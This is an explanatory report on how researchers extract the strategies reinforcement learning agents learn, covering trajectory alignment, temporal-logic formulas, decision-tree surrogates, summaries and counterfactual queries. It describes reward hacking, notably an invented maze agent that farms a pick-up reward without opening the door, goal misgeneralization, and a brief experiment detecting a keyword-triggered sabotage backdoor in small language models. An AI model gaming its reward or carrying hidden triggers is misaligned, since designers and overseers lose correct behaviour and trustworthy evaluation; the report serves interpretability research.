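# Extracting learned strategies from reinforcement learning agents: how to find what a policy has learned, when it learned it and under what conditions

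## Strategies, policies and the three meanings of "when"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a game or a simulator, and receives a numerical score for what happens. Over many attempts it comes to act in ways that raise the score. Such agents have mastered Go, StarCraft II and Texas Hold'em poker, but training produces only the behaviour, with no account of the plan behind it. Strategy extraction is the attempt to work out, from an agent's play or its inner workings, what it has learned to do, and then when it learned this and under what conditions.

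### States, rewards and policies

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a single number that scores the step. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses: it assigns to each state either one action or a probability for every action. One run of play is an episode, its record is a trajectory, and the total reward along it is the return. Researchers usually count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

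return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In a small invented game, a maze contains a key and a locked door. The agent can move in four directions, pick the key up and put it down. Walking into the door with the key in hand opens it, ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the door is still locked. With γ = 0.99, an agent that opens the door at step 30 gets a return of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, while one that opens it at step 60 gets about 0.55. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the shortfall of a policy's expected return against that of an optimal policy. If no agent could open the door before step 30 in that maze, the slower agent's regret is about 0.19.

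Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent plays many episodes, and a learning algorithm (a common one is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher returns become more likely. In two-player games, the agent often plays against a copy of itself (self-play), so its opponent gets stronger as it does. Engineers usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

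### Why a policy is opaque when every weight is in view

In most current work the policy is a neural network. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) sets out the arithmetic such a network performs. The network receives the state as a list of numbers, s. The first layer multiplies s by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative values with zero: h₁ = max(0, W₁s + b₁). Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, except that the last keeps negative values and produces one number per action. The agent takes the action with the largest number. Anyone who has the file of weights can repeat the calculation by hand.

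The printout isn't divided into parts that correspond to the game. The Atari policies that Kundu (2026) trained for *Same Fix, Different Weights* have 13,586 weights each. Each of the 128 inputs feeds all 64 units of the first layer, those units feed 64 more, and all of these feed each action, so no single weight stands for "follow the ball".

How opaque this makes a policy depends on its size, and language models have recently become able to interpret some policies from their weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no tools, could name the game a network played from 17,253 printed weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) reproduced the result, then tested Astra on networks trained on three new games. Astra recovered the board layout every time but mostly missed the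 mechanics. In a Whac-A-Mole game, it located all nine holes but mistook the action that whacks a mole for one the agent avoids. Each first-layer weight in these networks corresponds to a known square of the board, so interpreting them is largely a matter of reading a map of the board. Kundu's policies take the console's memory as input, which provides no such map. For those policies, Claude Opus 5.5 named three of the four games, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts.

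The strategy of a very small network can sometimes be read from its weights. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a mid-sized open model networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated two-choice games, and the model recovered the exact program in 62 of 66 replies. Some of those networks were trained by gradient descent, so training alone does not make a policy unreadable. But the networks that play Go or StarCraft well are orders of magnitude larger, and nobody can yet read their strategies from their weights.

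### What counts as a strategy

A policy covers every possible state, which is more detail than people usually want. Game theorists use "strategy" for what this report calls a policy, a complete set of instructions, but in the extraction literature the word means something smaller.

*Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games* (Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce, 2023) defines a strategy as a partial sequence of events that reaches some event of interest. An event combines the agent's action with the change it causes. In Pacman, "collect power-up" is an event, and "collect power-up, kill a ghost" is a strategy. The sequence is partial because it leaves out the moves in between and need not solve the whole game. It may also include events that did not help reach the event of interest. The method finds these sequences by comparing trajectories with an alignment algorithm from genetics.

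Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, also start from traces of an agent's behaviour (in their case StarCraft II battles), but they look for a description with three components: the condition under which the agent uses the strategy, the action it takes, and the goal it is trying to reach. They write these descriptions as logical formulas about time. A typical formula states that condition C holds at some point and that the agent then does A in at least a fraction r of the next d steps. They use a fraction because trained agents are erratic. An agent that does A on 95% of steps would not satisfy a formula that required A on every step.

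In the maze, the event definition gives "collect key, open door". The three-part definition gives something closer to an instruction: when the key is on the floor, go to it until it is in hand; when it is in hand, go to the door until the door opens. The second version is more useful for prediction because it includes the circumstances, but it is also easier to get wrong. A formula can mention only the features that somebody chose to record, so if nobody recorded whether the door was locked, more data won't add the lock to the description. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, take the instruction-like form further by learning strategies as executable programs from sequences of play.

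Both definitions treat a strategy as a recurring pattern of actions in a policy's play that leads to an identifiable result, and this report uses the term in that sense. Neither definition refers to training, so one can extract a strategy perfectly without knowing how it arose in training.

### Three questions in one word

"When does the agent fetch the key?" can mean at what point in training it learned to do so, under what training conditions it learned to, or in what game situations it does so. Each question needs different evidence.

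The moment of acquisition is the point in training at which a behaviour first becomes reliable. Suppose the maze agent trains for 5 million steps, with a checkpoint saved every 100,000, and each checkpoint is tested on 100 fresh mazes. The checkpoint at 2.3 million steps fetches the key and opens the door in 12 mazes, and the one at 2.4 million does so in 93. If "reliable" means at least 90 in 100, the agent acquired the strategy between those two checkpoints. A threshold above 93 would give a later date. Because the checkpoints are 100,000 steps apart, no analysis of them can date the acquisition more precisely. Real agents can also learn a behaviour in parts. In work by Goworek and colleagues, a Whac-A-Mole network with only ten million steps of training used six of the nine holes.

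Training conditions are the reward, environment, opponents and experience under which an agent does or does not learn the behaviour. Finding them for the maze means training again under different conditions. If every door is open, the agent never learns to fetch the key because it doesn't need one. If the mazes are so large that random wandering never brings a key to a door, the agent doesn't learn either, because it never receives the reward. It does learn when the doors are locked and the mazes are modest in size. Few people would think to vary some of the conditions that matter, such as episode length. In a game described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents gather apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes went on to collect more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

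Trigger conditions are the situations within an episode in which the finished policy shows the behaviour. Experimenters can test for them by placing the trained agent in situations they choose. When the agent starts with the key in hand, it walks straight to the door. If it still goes for the key first when the key is on the floor and the door is already open, its trigger is a loose key, whether or not the door is locked.

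That last result is invented, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar one. An agent collected keys in a maze and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was sensible. When the proportions were reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Scarce keys were a training condition of the hoarding but not a trigger condition, since the hoarding continued when keys were plentiful.

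Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why play during training can hide such a gap. They call a level "non-distinguishing" when every policy that is optimal for a stand-in goal is also optimal for the intended one. In the maze, a training set in which every door is locked consists entirely of such levels, because "fetch any loose key" and "fetch the key if the door is locked" produce identical play. They prove that when the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, some policy can pass as adequately trained and still pursue the stand-in goal once conditions change. The theorem establishes only that this can happen. Langosco and colleagues tested how much a small change in the training levels matters in one game, CoinRun. Agents that had always found the coin at the far end of the level ran to the end and generally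 ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it.

Answering one question therefore leaves the other two open. The date of 2.4 million steps comes from a single run with both locked doors and modest mazes, so it cannot show which of those mattered. Training only with locked doors is consistent with two triggers. An agent that goes for any loose key might have learned to do so because keys open doors or because it was rewarded for picking them up.

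### When the reward is the problem

Rewarding key pick-ups, a natural thing to try if learning is slow, shows how a training condition can go wrong. With an added reward of 0.1 per pick-up, an agent that takes the key at step 10 and opens the door at step 30 earns about 0.83. An agent that also takes the key at step 10, but then repeatedly puts it down and picks it up until time runs out, earns about 3.9 without ever opening the door.

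This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which separates the true reward from the proxy that the agent receives. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, so practically every useful proxy is hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, relative to a base policy. For example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way, which is the base policy here. An agent hacks this proxy when it optimises speed and ends up with a lower true reward than ordinary human driving achieves.

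A reward hacker scores well on its training reward, but the key-hoarding agent of Langosco and colleagues scored badly on its own in the new mazes, so it was not reward hacking. Recorded play can look much the same in both cases, with an agent collecting keys and ignoring what they open. Reward hacking calls for a better reward, while the key-hoarding agent needed more varied training levels.

### What each level of access can answer

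The materials available to an investigator determine which of the three questions he or she can answer. AI auditors usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but definitions of grey-box access differ. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it as a limited view of a model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines it as access to logs and prompts but not internals. It is therefore safer to list the materials themselves.

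| Material | Moment of acquisition | Training conditions | Trigger conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded play of the finished agent | No | No | Only for situations that occur in the record |
| Free queries to the agent | No | No | Yes, for situations someone thinks to try |
| Network internals | No | Faint traces | Suggests candidates, which queries must confirm |
| Saved checkpoints | Yes, to within the spacing of the checkpoints | No, since they come from one run | Yes, at each stage of training |
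| Control of training | Yes, for the new runs | Yes | Yes |

Recorded play and free queries both count as black-box access, but queries can reveal much more. A record of the maze agent in training will never include an open door, whereas an investigator with queries can open the door and see what the agent does. Crayton measured how much queries help on eight small hidden programs. A simple search that knew the number of internal states recovered none of them without queries, five with 16 queries and all eight with 256. Those programs have only two possible inputs per round. For large models, as *Expanding External Access* points out, sampling cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs, and any practical number of tries can miss a rare trigger.

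Examining a network's internals helps when its behaviour can't show how it computes. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. But internals can reveal that two models differ without revealing what triggers the difference. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra which of two small language models had been sabotaged to produce gibberish in response to a certain keyword. Using only the weights, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the sabotage had continued throughout training, but it never found the keyword.

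A network's weights retain some information about its training. In the board-game networks, the weights for an input square that was always empty during training keep their small initial values, so the first layer roughly records where objects appeared. There is little evidence that more of the training history can be recovered from a network's weights. When Kundu asked Claude which language three text models had trained on, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one model had trained on Python code and another on romanised Japanese.

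Checkpoints can show when during training a behaviour appeared, which a finished network cannot. A dated archive of play from the training run can partly show this too. Only someone who controls training can change one condition, hold the rest fixed and see whether the behaviour still appears. This control is also the most expensive kind of access to obtain, and a repeated run may not reproduce the original timing. With a different random seed, the maze agent might learn to fetch the key at 1.8 million steps, or at 3 million. Most outsiders have none of these materials and must work from recorded games.

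## Finding strategies in recorded play

Most moves in a recorded game have little to do with strategy. The maze agent's record consists mainly of steps along corridors, with one key and one door among them. Extraction methods pick out the events that matter by comparison, setting one game beside another, or a trained agent's games beside those of an agent that acts at random. They work on sequences of states and actions. (Agents built on language models also leave written transcripts, which call for other methods.)

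### Aligning two games

The algorithm that Vadakattu and colleagues borrowed from genetics, Smith-Waterman, fills in a table with a row for each event in game A and a column for each event in game B. The number in each cell, H(i, j), is the score of the best alignment that ends at event i of A and event j of B. With 2 points for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a skipped event, H(i, j) is the largest of these:

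- 0
- H(i−1, j−1) + 2 if the two events match, or H(i−1, j−1) − 1 if they differ
- H(i−1, j) − 1, which skips an event in A
- H(i, j−1) − 1, which skips an event in B

The zero lets an alignment begin anywhere, so unrelated openings cost nothing.

Take two short runs of the maze, in a version where the agent can also wait: LEFT, KEY, RIGHT, DOOR and KEY, WAIT, RIGHT, DOOR. Starting from a border of zeros, the table comes out like this:

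| | KEY | WAIT | RIGHT | DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEY | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RIGHT | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| DOOR | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Matching the two KEY events adds 2 points, skipping WAIT subtracts 1, and the matches on RIGHT and DOOR add 2 each, so the best alignment scores 2 − 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. To recover it, the algorithm starts at the cell containing the 5 and steps back through the cells that produced each score until it reaches a zero. The result is KEY, RIGHT, DOOR. LEFT is excluded because it comes before the alignment begins.

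RIGHT remains, although it is only a step on the way to the door. To deal with such moves, Vadakattu and colleagues removed the penalty for skipped events, since the number of moves between a key and a door doesn't matter. They also multiplied each match or mismatch score by a weight that reflects how strongly the event is associated with success.

An event's weight is the share of successful games that contain it minus the share of unsuccessful games that do. For killing a ghost in Pacman, the successful games were 100 trajectories in which the trained agent killed one, ending at the kill, and the unsuccessful games were 100 from a random agent that never did. The random games were trimmed to similar lengths, because a random agent that wanders for long enough picks up a power-up anyway. If power-ups appear in all of the successful games and 20% of the others, their weight is 0.8. Moving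 appears in every game, so its weight is 0. The method discards events with weights below 0.1, which in the maze would remove RIGHT and leave KEY, DOOR. It then groups the trajectories by their remaining events and aligns the shortest trajectory in each group with all the others, and each alignment yields a candidate strategy.

The extraction was run 50 times on each of three games, which had been rebuilt as text so that every event had a name. In Pacman, every run found the strategy "power-up, kill a ghost". In Bank Heist, where the player robs banks while being chased by police cars, every run found "rob bank, drop dynamite, destroy police car", but 98% also found a version without the dynamite.

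The results were messier for a dungeon game in which swords and guns kill monsters and a key opens the door. The obvious strategy, "collect key, unlock door", appeared in only 68% of runs, while a longer version with a sword and a dead monster appeared in all of them. "Collect key, kill a monster" appeared as a strategy in 88% of runs, although keys do nothing to monsters, because the agent scores best by doing both. Comparison with a random agent filters out what any agent would do, but not what a competent agent does for unrelated reasons. Small samples make the problem worse. The key's average weight for killing monsters was 0.75 with 10 trajectories of each kind and about 0.2 with 50 or more.

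Vadakattu and colleagues judged the output by whether it looked reasonable to them. This shows that the method finds familiar strategies in familiar games, but not that it would find a strategy nobody had thought of.

### From StarCraft replays to logical formulas

Sequeira and colleagues had a more reliable check, because they had written the rules that one of the agents they studied followed. In their StarCraft II scenario, the agent commands a small army and must destroy the enemy's command centre. Tanks may defend the centre, and terrain may block the way. The agent can first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. The most valuable is the Starport, which supplies aircraft that no enemy unit can shoot down.

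They recorded 1,000 games each from the rule-following expert, a trained agent and a random agent. Software converted every time step into 51 features, such as whether enemy units were defending the Starport, whether ground units were advancing on the command centre and which army was stronger. It then turned each game into a list of numbers recording how often and how early each condition held and which actions tended to follow which. A clustering algorithm grouped games with similar lists. For both the expert and the trained agent, the best division was into four groups.

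Within each group, the program searches for formulas of two types. One is the condition-action form already described, in which C holds "at some point" and the agent then mostly does A. The other links an action to a goal: the agent does A most of the time until G holds. The program fills these templates with combinations of features and scores each formula by how well it separates the agent from a random one. If a share p of the agent's games satisfy the formula, and a smaller share q of the random games do, the score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

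score = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A formula that holds in 72% of the agent's games and 54% of the random ones scores 0.07, while one that holds in all of the agent's games and 4% of the random ones scores more than 3.

The formulas matched most of the expert's behaviour. In one group of games, the aircraft attacked the command centre every time while the ground units stayed put, as the expert's rules require once it has aircraft. In another, the expert tended to keep its ground units still when there was no Starport and the command centre had defenders. The method recovered only half of a third rule, under which the expert attacks the command centre directly if it is undefended and the centre lane is clear. The clear lane was not among the three best-scoring conditions for that group. The test was also fairly easy because Sequeira and colleagues had chosen the features partly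 by looking at the expert's rules.

The trained agent played poorly, destroying the command centre in 13% of its games, compared with 52% for the expert and 4% for the random agent. In 158 of the 900 games that Sequeira and colleagues clustered, it captured the Starport and then attacked with aircraft, much as the expert did. In the largest group, of 535 games, it usually went for one of the secondary objectives and then wandered around the middle of the map. No formula described the wandering, and the researchers attributed it to indecision rather than learned behaviour. That explanation is a guess, because the wandering could be a learned pattern that the two templates cannot express.

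The words "at some point" in the first template also make the formula easy to satisfy. One occasion is enough, so an agent that encounters the condition ten times and responds once satisfies the formula as fully as an agent that responds every time. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) adds that a policy can satisfy a formula even when some of the formula's clauses had no bearing on what the policy learned. In its example, two equally successful paths across a frozen lake give opposite results on a vacuity check, which determines whether a clause holds only because nothing ever tested it.

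A different comparison could help filter out strategies that merely accompany competent play. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) learns formulas that separate desirable from undesirable strategies, both produced by reinforcement learning. When both agents are competent, this comparison excludes whatever they have in common.

### Predicting which strategy comes next

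Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) looked for trigger conditions more directly. In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, they trained a decision tree to predict the agent's strategy from the current situation. The agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid, collecting up to three fuel pods and heading for a goal while an adversary chases it.

They began with a list of milestones: reaching a pod, reaching the goal and getting caught. Each time step gets a label according to the next milestone the agent reaches. If it collects a pod at step 12, the steps leading up to that count as going for the pod, and the label also records whether the pod was the closest to the agent, the closest to the goal or the farthest from the adversary. They described each step with 132 features, made up of positions, distances and comparisons between distances. The learning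 algorithm finds the feature and cut-off that best separate the labels, splits the data there, and repeats the process within each part. The result is a flowchart. One branch of it sends the agent straight to the goal if the goal is nearer than the pod closest to the goal. (Other trees imitate the whole policy and choose an action in every state, whereas this one predicts only the next milestone.)

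The tree identified the correct strategy at 78% of time steps, but this figure is inflated because some strategies are much more common than others. When every strategy counts equally, accuracy falls to 44%, so the tree identifies the agent's common strategies fairly well but its rarer ones poorly. A second tree used only the starting position to predict whether the agent would succeed. Its accuracy was 87%, or 66% when successes and failures count equally. Guessing would score 50% on the second measure.

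The labels are also assigned in hindsight, so an agent that happens to run over a pod while fleeing the adversary is labeled "going for the pod". Acharya and colleagues left failed games out of the strategy tree, so the tree cannot show which situations lead the agent into a plan that gets it caught.

Recorded play can also come from imaginary games. This agent had learned a model of how the game responds to its actions, and Acharya and colleagues used that model to generate games. A tree trained on these imaginary games did nearly as well on real ones, at 76% and 38%. This could be useful where real trials are slow or dangerous, though the tree inherits any errors in the model.

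### Summaries for human viewers

Another approach does without a list of chosen features: show people clips of the agent and let them draw their own conclusions. Nobody can watch thousands of games, so the problem is which moments to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, selected those in which the choice of action matters most. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, give the formula for the importance of a state s:

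I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. Recorded moves do not include these values, so this method also needs either the agent's own estimates of them or extra simulation.

The formula finds states in which a mistake loses much of the reward, so it can miss a strategy that consists largely of moves that are easy to undo. In the maze, when the agent stands at the door with the key, opening the door is worth 1. Stepping away and back first delays the reward by two steps, which reduces its value to 0.99², or 0.98, so the importance of the state is only 0.02. Picking up the key scores no higher. If a pit near the door ended the episode without reward, the squares beside it would score close to 1, and clips of the agent walking past the pit would fill the summary.

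Even so, Amir and Amir found that viewers judged agents' abilities better from these clips than from baseline summaries, and better still when the algorithm also favoured variety. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), viewers in that study correctly judged which of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training played better. Viewers can thus use clips to rank checkpoints by skill, but working out what each agent has learned is harder.

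People may also generalise from the same clips in different ways. One viewer might predict the agent's actions by copying those in the clips, while another might infer the agent's goal and predict from that. Amir and colleagues report that in computational tests, a summary designed for one way of generalising often led to poor predictions when the learner used another.

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let viewers choose the clips. The user works from drop-down menus to pick a starting situation, an ending and any constraints on what happens in between. The system turns these into a temporal-logic formula and retrieves the matching clips. Their Frogger agent, which must cross a road and a river, sometimes hopped backwards for no visible reason. A user who notices this can ask for every clip in which it hops back although the road ahead is clear. In a test with participants who knew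 some AI, those who used the system were better at finding faults in an agent than those who saw a fixed summary.

Teams of agents are harder to summarise. Showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately can mislead, because the agents may not usually carry out those sequences together. In a study of 20 people, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that participants answered questions about coordination better when the summary showed cooperation explicitly.

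### Summaries written by a language model

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses text instead of clips. A program converts 50 episodes into descriptions of what the agent saw and did, and a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) writes a summary of the agent's habits from these. For an agent that could see only a 3 × 3 area, the summary described a "right-wall method" of going forward until blocked and then turning.

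To check the summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the model's points, with partial matches counting as half. For example, they all rejected the model's claim that an agent often checks for walls in neighbouring squares.

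Admoni and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. The study used three agents that had to fetch a key and unlock a door: an efficient one, a short-sighted one and one that acted at random. In the first task, each participant watched two minutes of the efficient or the short-sighted agent and then rated two summaries of it, one in text and one made of HIGHLIGHTS clips. Most participants (75.5%) found the text better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

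The second task tested whether the summaries helped people recognize the agents. Participants received only text or only clips, and had to pick each agent out of three short videos. Both groups beat random guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). Those who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers about the short-sighted agent.

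Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent turned where it did. But the language model had received only descriptions of what happened and the running score, so it inferred any reasons it gave from the agent's behaviour. People watching the clips also have to infer the agent's reasons, but they know the inferences are their own.

### Watching an agent learn

*Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied what people infer when they watch an agent during training. In a first study, nine people thought aloud as they watched a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake. Their remarks fell into four themes: the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

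The second study had 34 participants and two simulated robots. One robot had to clean up dirt and leave a room without breaking anything, and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. Hilpert and colleagues saved each robot's policy at regular intervals, recorded it in action and cut the footage into an early, a middle and a late clip. After each clip, participants estimated as a percentage how far the robot had learned its task and answered questions on the four themes.

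Participants' estimates rose from clip to clip and followed the robots' actual progress. Participants thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the pushing robot later, which matched the rewards the two had earned. But with three clips per robot, viewers can locate a change only to within about a third of the training run.

Participants' accounts of what the robots were learning are less reliable. They had read the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand, so it proves little that they could name the goals. In the first study, one viewer thought that the agent wanted to cross the lake "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. In the second, a participant thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants to learn where the obstacles were. That robot used tabular Q-learning, which stores one number for each action in each state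 and does not group states into quadrants. Viewers can apparently see that an agent is improving, but they tend to explain the improvement as they would explain a person's.

### Changing the state to test a pattern

All of these methods, whether a program or a person does the comparing, rely on which events occurred together in the recorded games, even by chance. That is how the key became part of a strategy for killing monsters. The recorded games may also lack the situation needed to answer a question, such as an open door in the maze, and more games of the same kind won't help. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) adds that such methods mostly translate policies into rules without explaining why the behaviours arise.

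Queries can fill that gap in the record. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches systematically for the changes to a state that alter an agent's action. It describes each state as a list of features. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical features (such as position) plus the number of other features (such as the passenger's destination) that differ. Starting from one state, the algorithm queries the policy in every state at a distance of one and continues outwards from those where the action stays the same. The connected set of states with the same action, called the robustness region, shows which features the agent ignores. The nearest states in which the action changes, called minimal counterfactuals, show which features it responds to.

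Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to an agent that drives a taxi around a 5 × 5 grid, comparing its policy before training, halfway through and at the end. In one test state, the taxi is on the same square as its passenger. Before training, the agent drives north into a wall, and it does the same throughout a region of nine states with no obvious connection. Halfway through, it picks up the passenger, and the region has shrunk to three states that differ only in the destination. If the taxi or the passenger is moved, the agent drives instead. The result is the same at the end of training.

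In another test state, the passenger is elsewhere and the taxi should drive south. Halfway through training, the agent drives north, and any single change to the state alters its action, so the region contains only that state. By the end of training, it drives south, and the region contains 125 states. In these two situations, the agent had learned when to pick up a passenger by the halfway point, but not which way to drive. Reward alone would not have shown this difference. However, three checkpoints from one run show only roughly when each was learned. Region size is also hard to interpret by itself, because a small region can reflect precision, as the three-state region did, or confusion, as the one-state region did.

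The method can also distinguish moves that look the same on record. In a small navigation game, a trained agent moved forward in two states. One belonged to a region of 16 states in which the agent moved forward. The other's region had only two states, and the agent turned instead when placed one square higher.

The same kind of query could test the dubious strategies from the dungeon game. If the agent attacks a monster when it has a sword and a key, an investigator can remove the key and see whether the agent still attacks, then put the key back and remove the sword. The test state needs some care, because different strategies can produce the same action. Suppose the maze agent is walking left towards a key and an investigator unlocks the door. If the door is also to the left, the agent will keep walking left whether it is after the key or the door. The key and the door have to be in opposite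 directions for the query to distinguish "fetch any loose key" from "fetch the key if the door is locked".

STACHE works best in small worlds. The search takes longer as the region grows, although a shorter version stops once it has found the nearest changes that alter the action. It also needs features that a person can interpret, unlike raw pixels. Some of the states it constructs can never arise in play. In the taxi game, 96 of the 500 states are unreachable, and what the agent would do in them doesn't affect its play. Each query also tests a single action rather than the sequence that makes up a strategy, so to find out whether the agent would carry out the whole plan, an investigator has to start the agent in the altered state and let it play on.

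## Copying the policy into rules a person can read

An investigator can record which actions an agent chooses in several thousand situations, train a simpler model to choose the same actions, and then read that model instead of the network. Researchers call this policy distillation and the simpler model a surrogate policy. Most surrogates are decision trees, but some are linear formulas or short programs.

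### Why the copy has to play

The simplest method is to record the states the original agent visits and the action it takes in each, then fit a tree that predicts the action from the state. Fitting works as it did for Acharya and colleagues' flowchart, except that the labels are actions instead of milestones. For the maze agent, the first split in a good tree might be whether the agent has the key. The next splits would depend on where the key is if the agent doesn't have it, and on the door if it does.

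Such a tree can predict the recorded moves well and still play badly. Suppose it turns left at a junction where the original policy always turns right, and enters a dead end. The original never went there, so the training data doesn't show how to get out, and the tree is likely to make a second mistake. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the tree play and recording what the original would do in each state the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the old ones, fits a new tree and repeats the process.

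Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a step to this loop. Their algorithm, VIPER, weights each state by the cost of the worst possible mistake there:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the original agent keeps playing. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q, a state's weight equals the importance score that Amir and colleagues used to choose clips. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights. In the maze with a pit, a square beside the pit counts about 50 times as much as one in a corridor, where a wrong step only causes a short delay. A tree with few branches will therefore use them to avoid the pit before it uses any to find the shortest route.

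The maze door also gets a low weight, because the formula assumes that the original policy takes over after one mistake. But a copy that always steps back from the door will never open it. Letting the copy play makes up for the low weight. If the copy first reaches the door at step 29, it will return about 85 times before the episode ends, and each visit adds another example of the right move.

In Atari Pong, with inputs such as the ball's position and speed, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967. (A node is either a question or a final action.) To score 20 points out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

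DAgger and VIPER both need to query the original policy throughout. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method that works from fixed recordings that include the original's value estimates. It fits a linear policy, giving more weight to the decisions that affect the return most. Their copy of a trading agent came down to one rule: buy when there are more buy orders than sell orders at the best prices, and sell when there are fewer. They judged the copy by its profits, which were reasonably close to the original's. But two traders can earn similar profits from different trades, so this doesn't establish that the original followed the same rule.

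### Agreement and performance

The usual measure of agreement is fidelity, the share of test states in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

Here S is the set of test states, π is the original policy and π̂ is the copy. The bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ.

Fidelity can be badly misleading because it counts every state equally. For example, 100 states from the maze agent's games might include 95 steps along corridors, three states at the key and two at the door. One copy matches the original in all the corridor states but walks past the key and steps back from the door, so its fidelity is 95% but its return is 0. A second copy matches the original at the key and the door but takes a different, equally short route in 20 of the corridor states. It earns the same return as the original with a fidelity of 80%.

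Bastani and colleagues proved that a copy can match a policy's actions in almost every state and still earn arbitrarily less reward. In their example, the agent moves along a line of states, and the best policy goes left, then turns off just before the end to collect a reward of T, where T is also the length of the game. A copy that always goes left differs from this policy in only one state but earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right differs almost everywhere but collects a reward at the other end that is less than one point below T.

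A fidelity score therefore guarantees very little about performance. The standard worst-case bound on the lost return is 2Rε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the rate of disagreement. For the maze, with γ = 0.99 and 5% disagreement, it allows a loss of up to 1,000, although no return there can exceed 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, replaces the bound with a sum over the states where the two policies disagree:

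lost return = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s) A(s)

In this formula, d(s) is the share of time the original spends in state s, with later steps weighted less, and A(s) is what the copy would gain by taking the original's action there once. On a key-and-door task with 16,944 states, this guarantee was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the worst-case bound. The sum also shows which disagreements matter, but it can be misleading. If a copy fails at both the key and the door, the whole loss appears at the door, because picking up the key gains nothing until the copy can use it.

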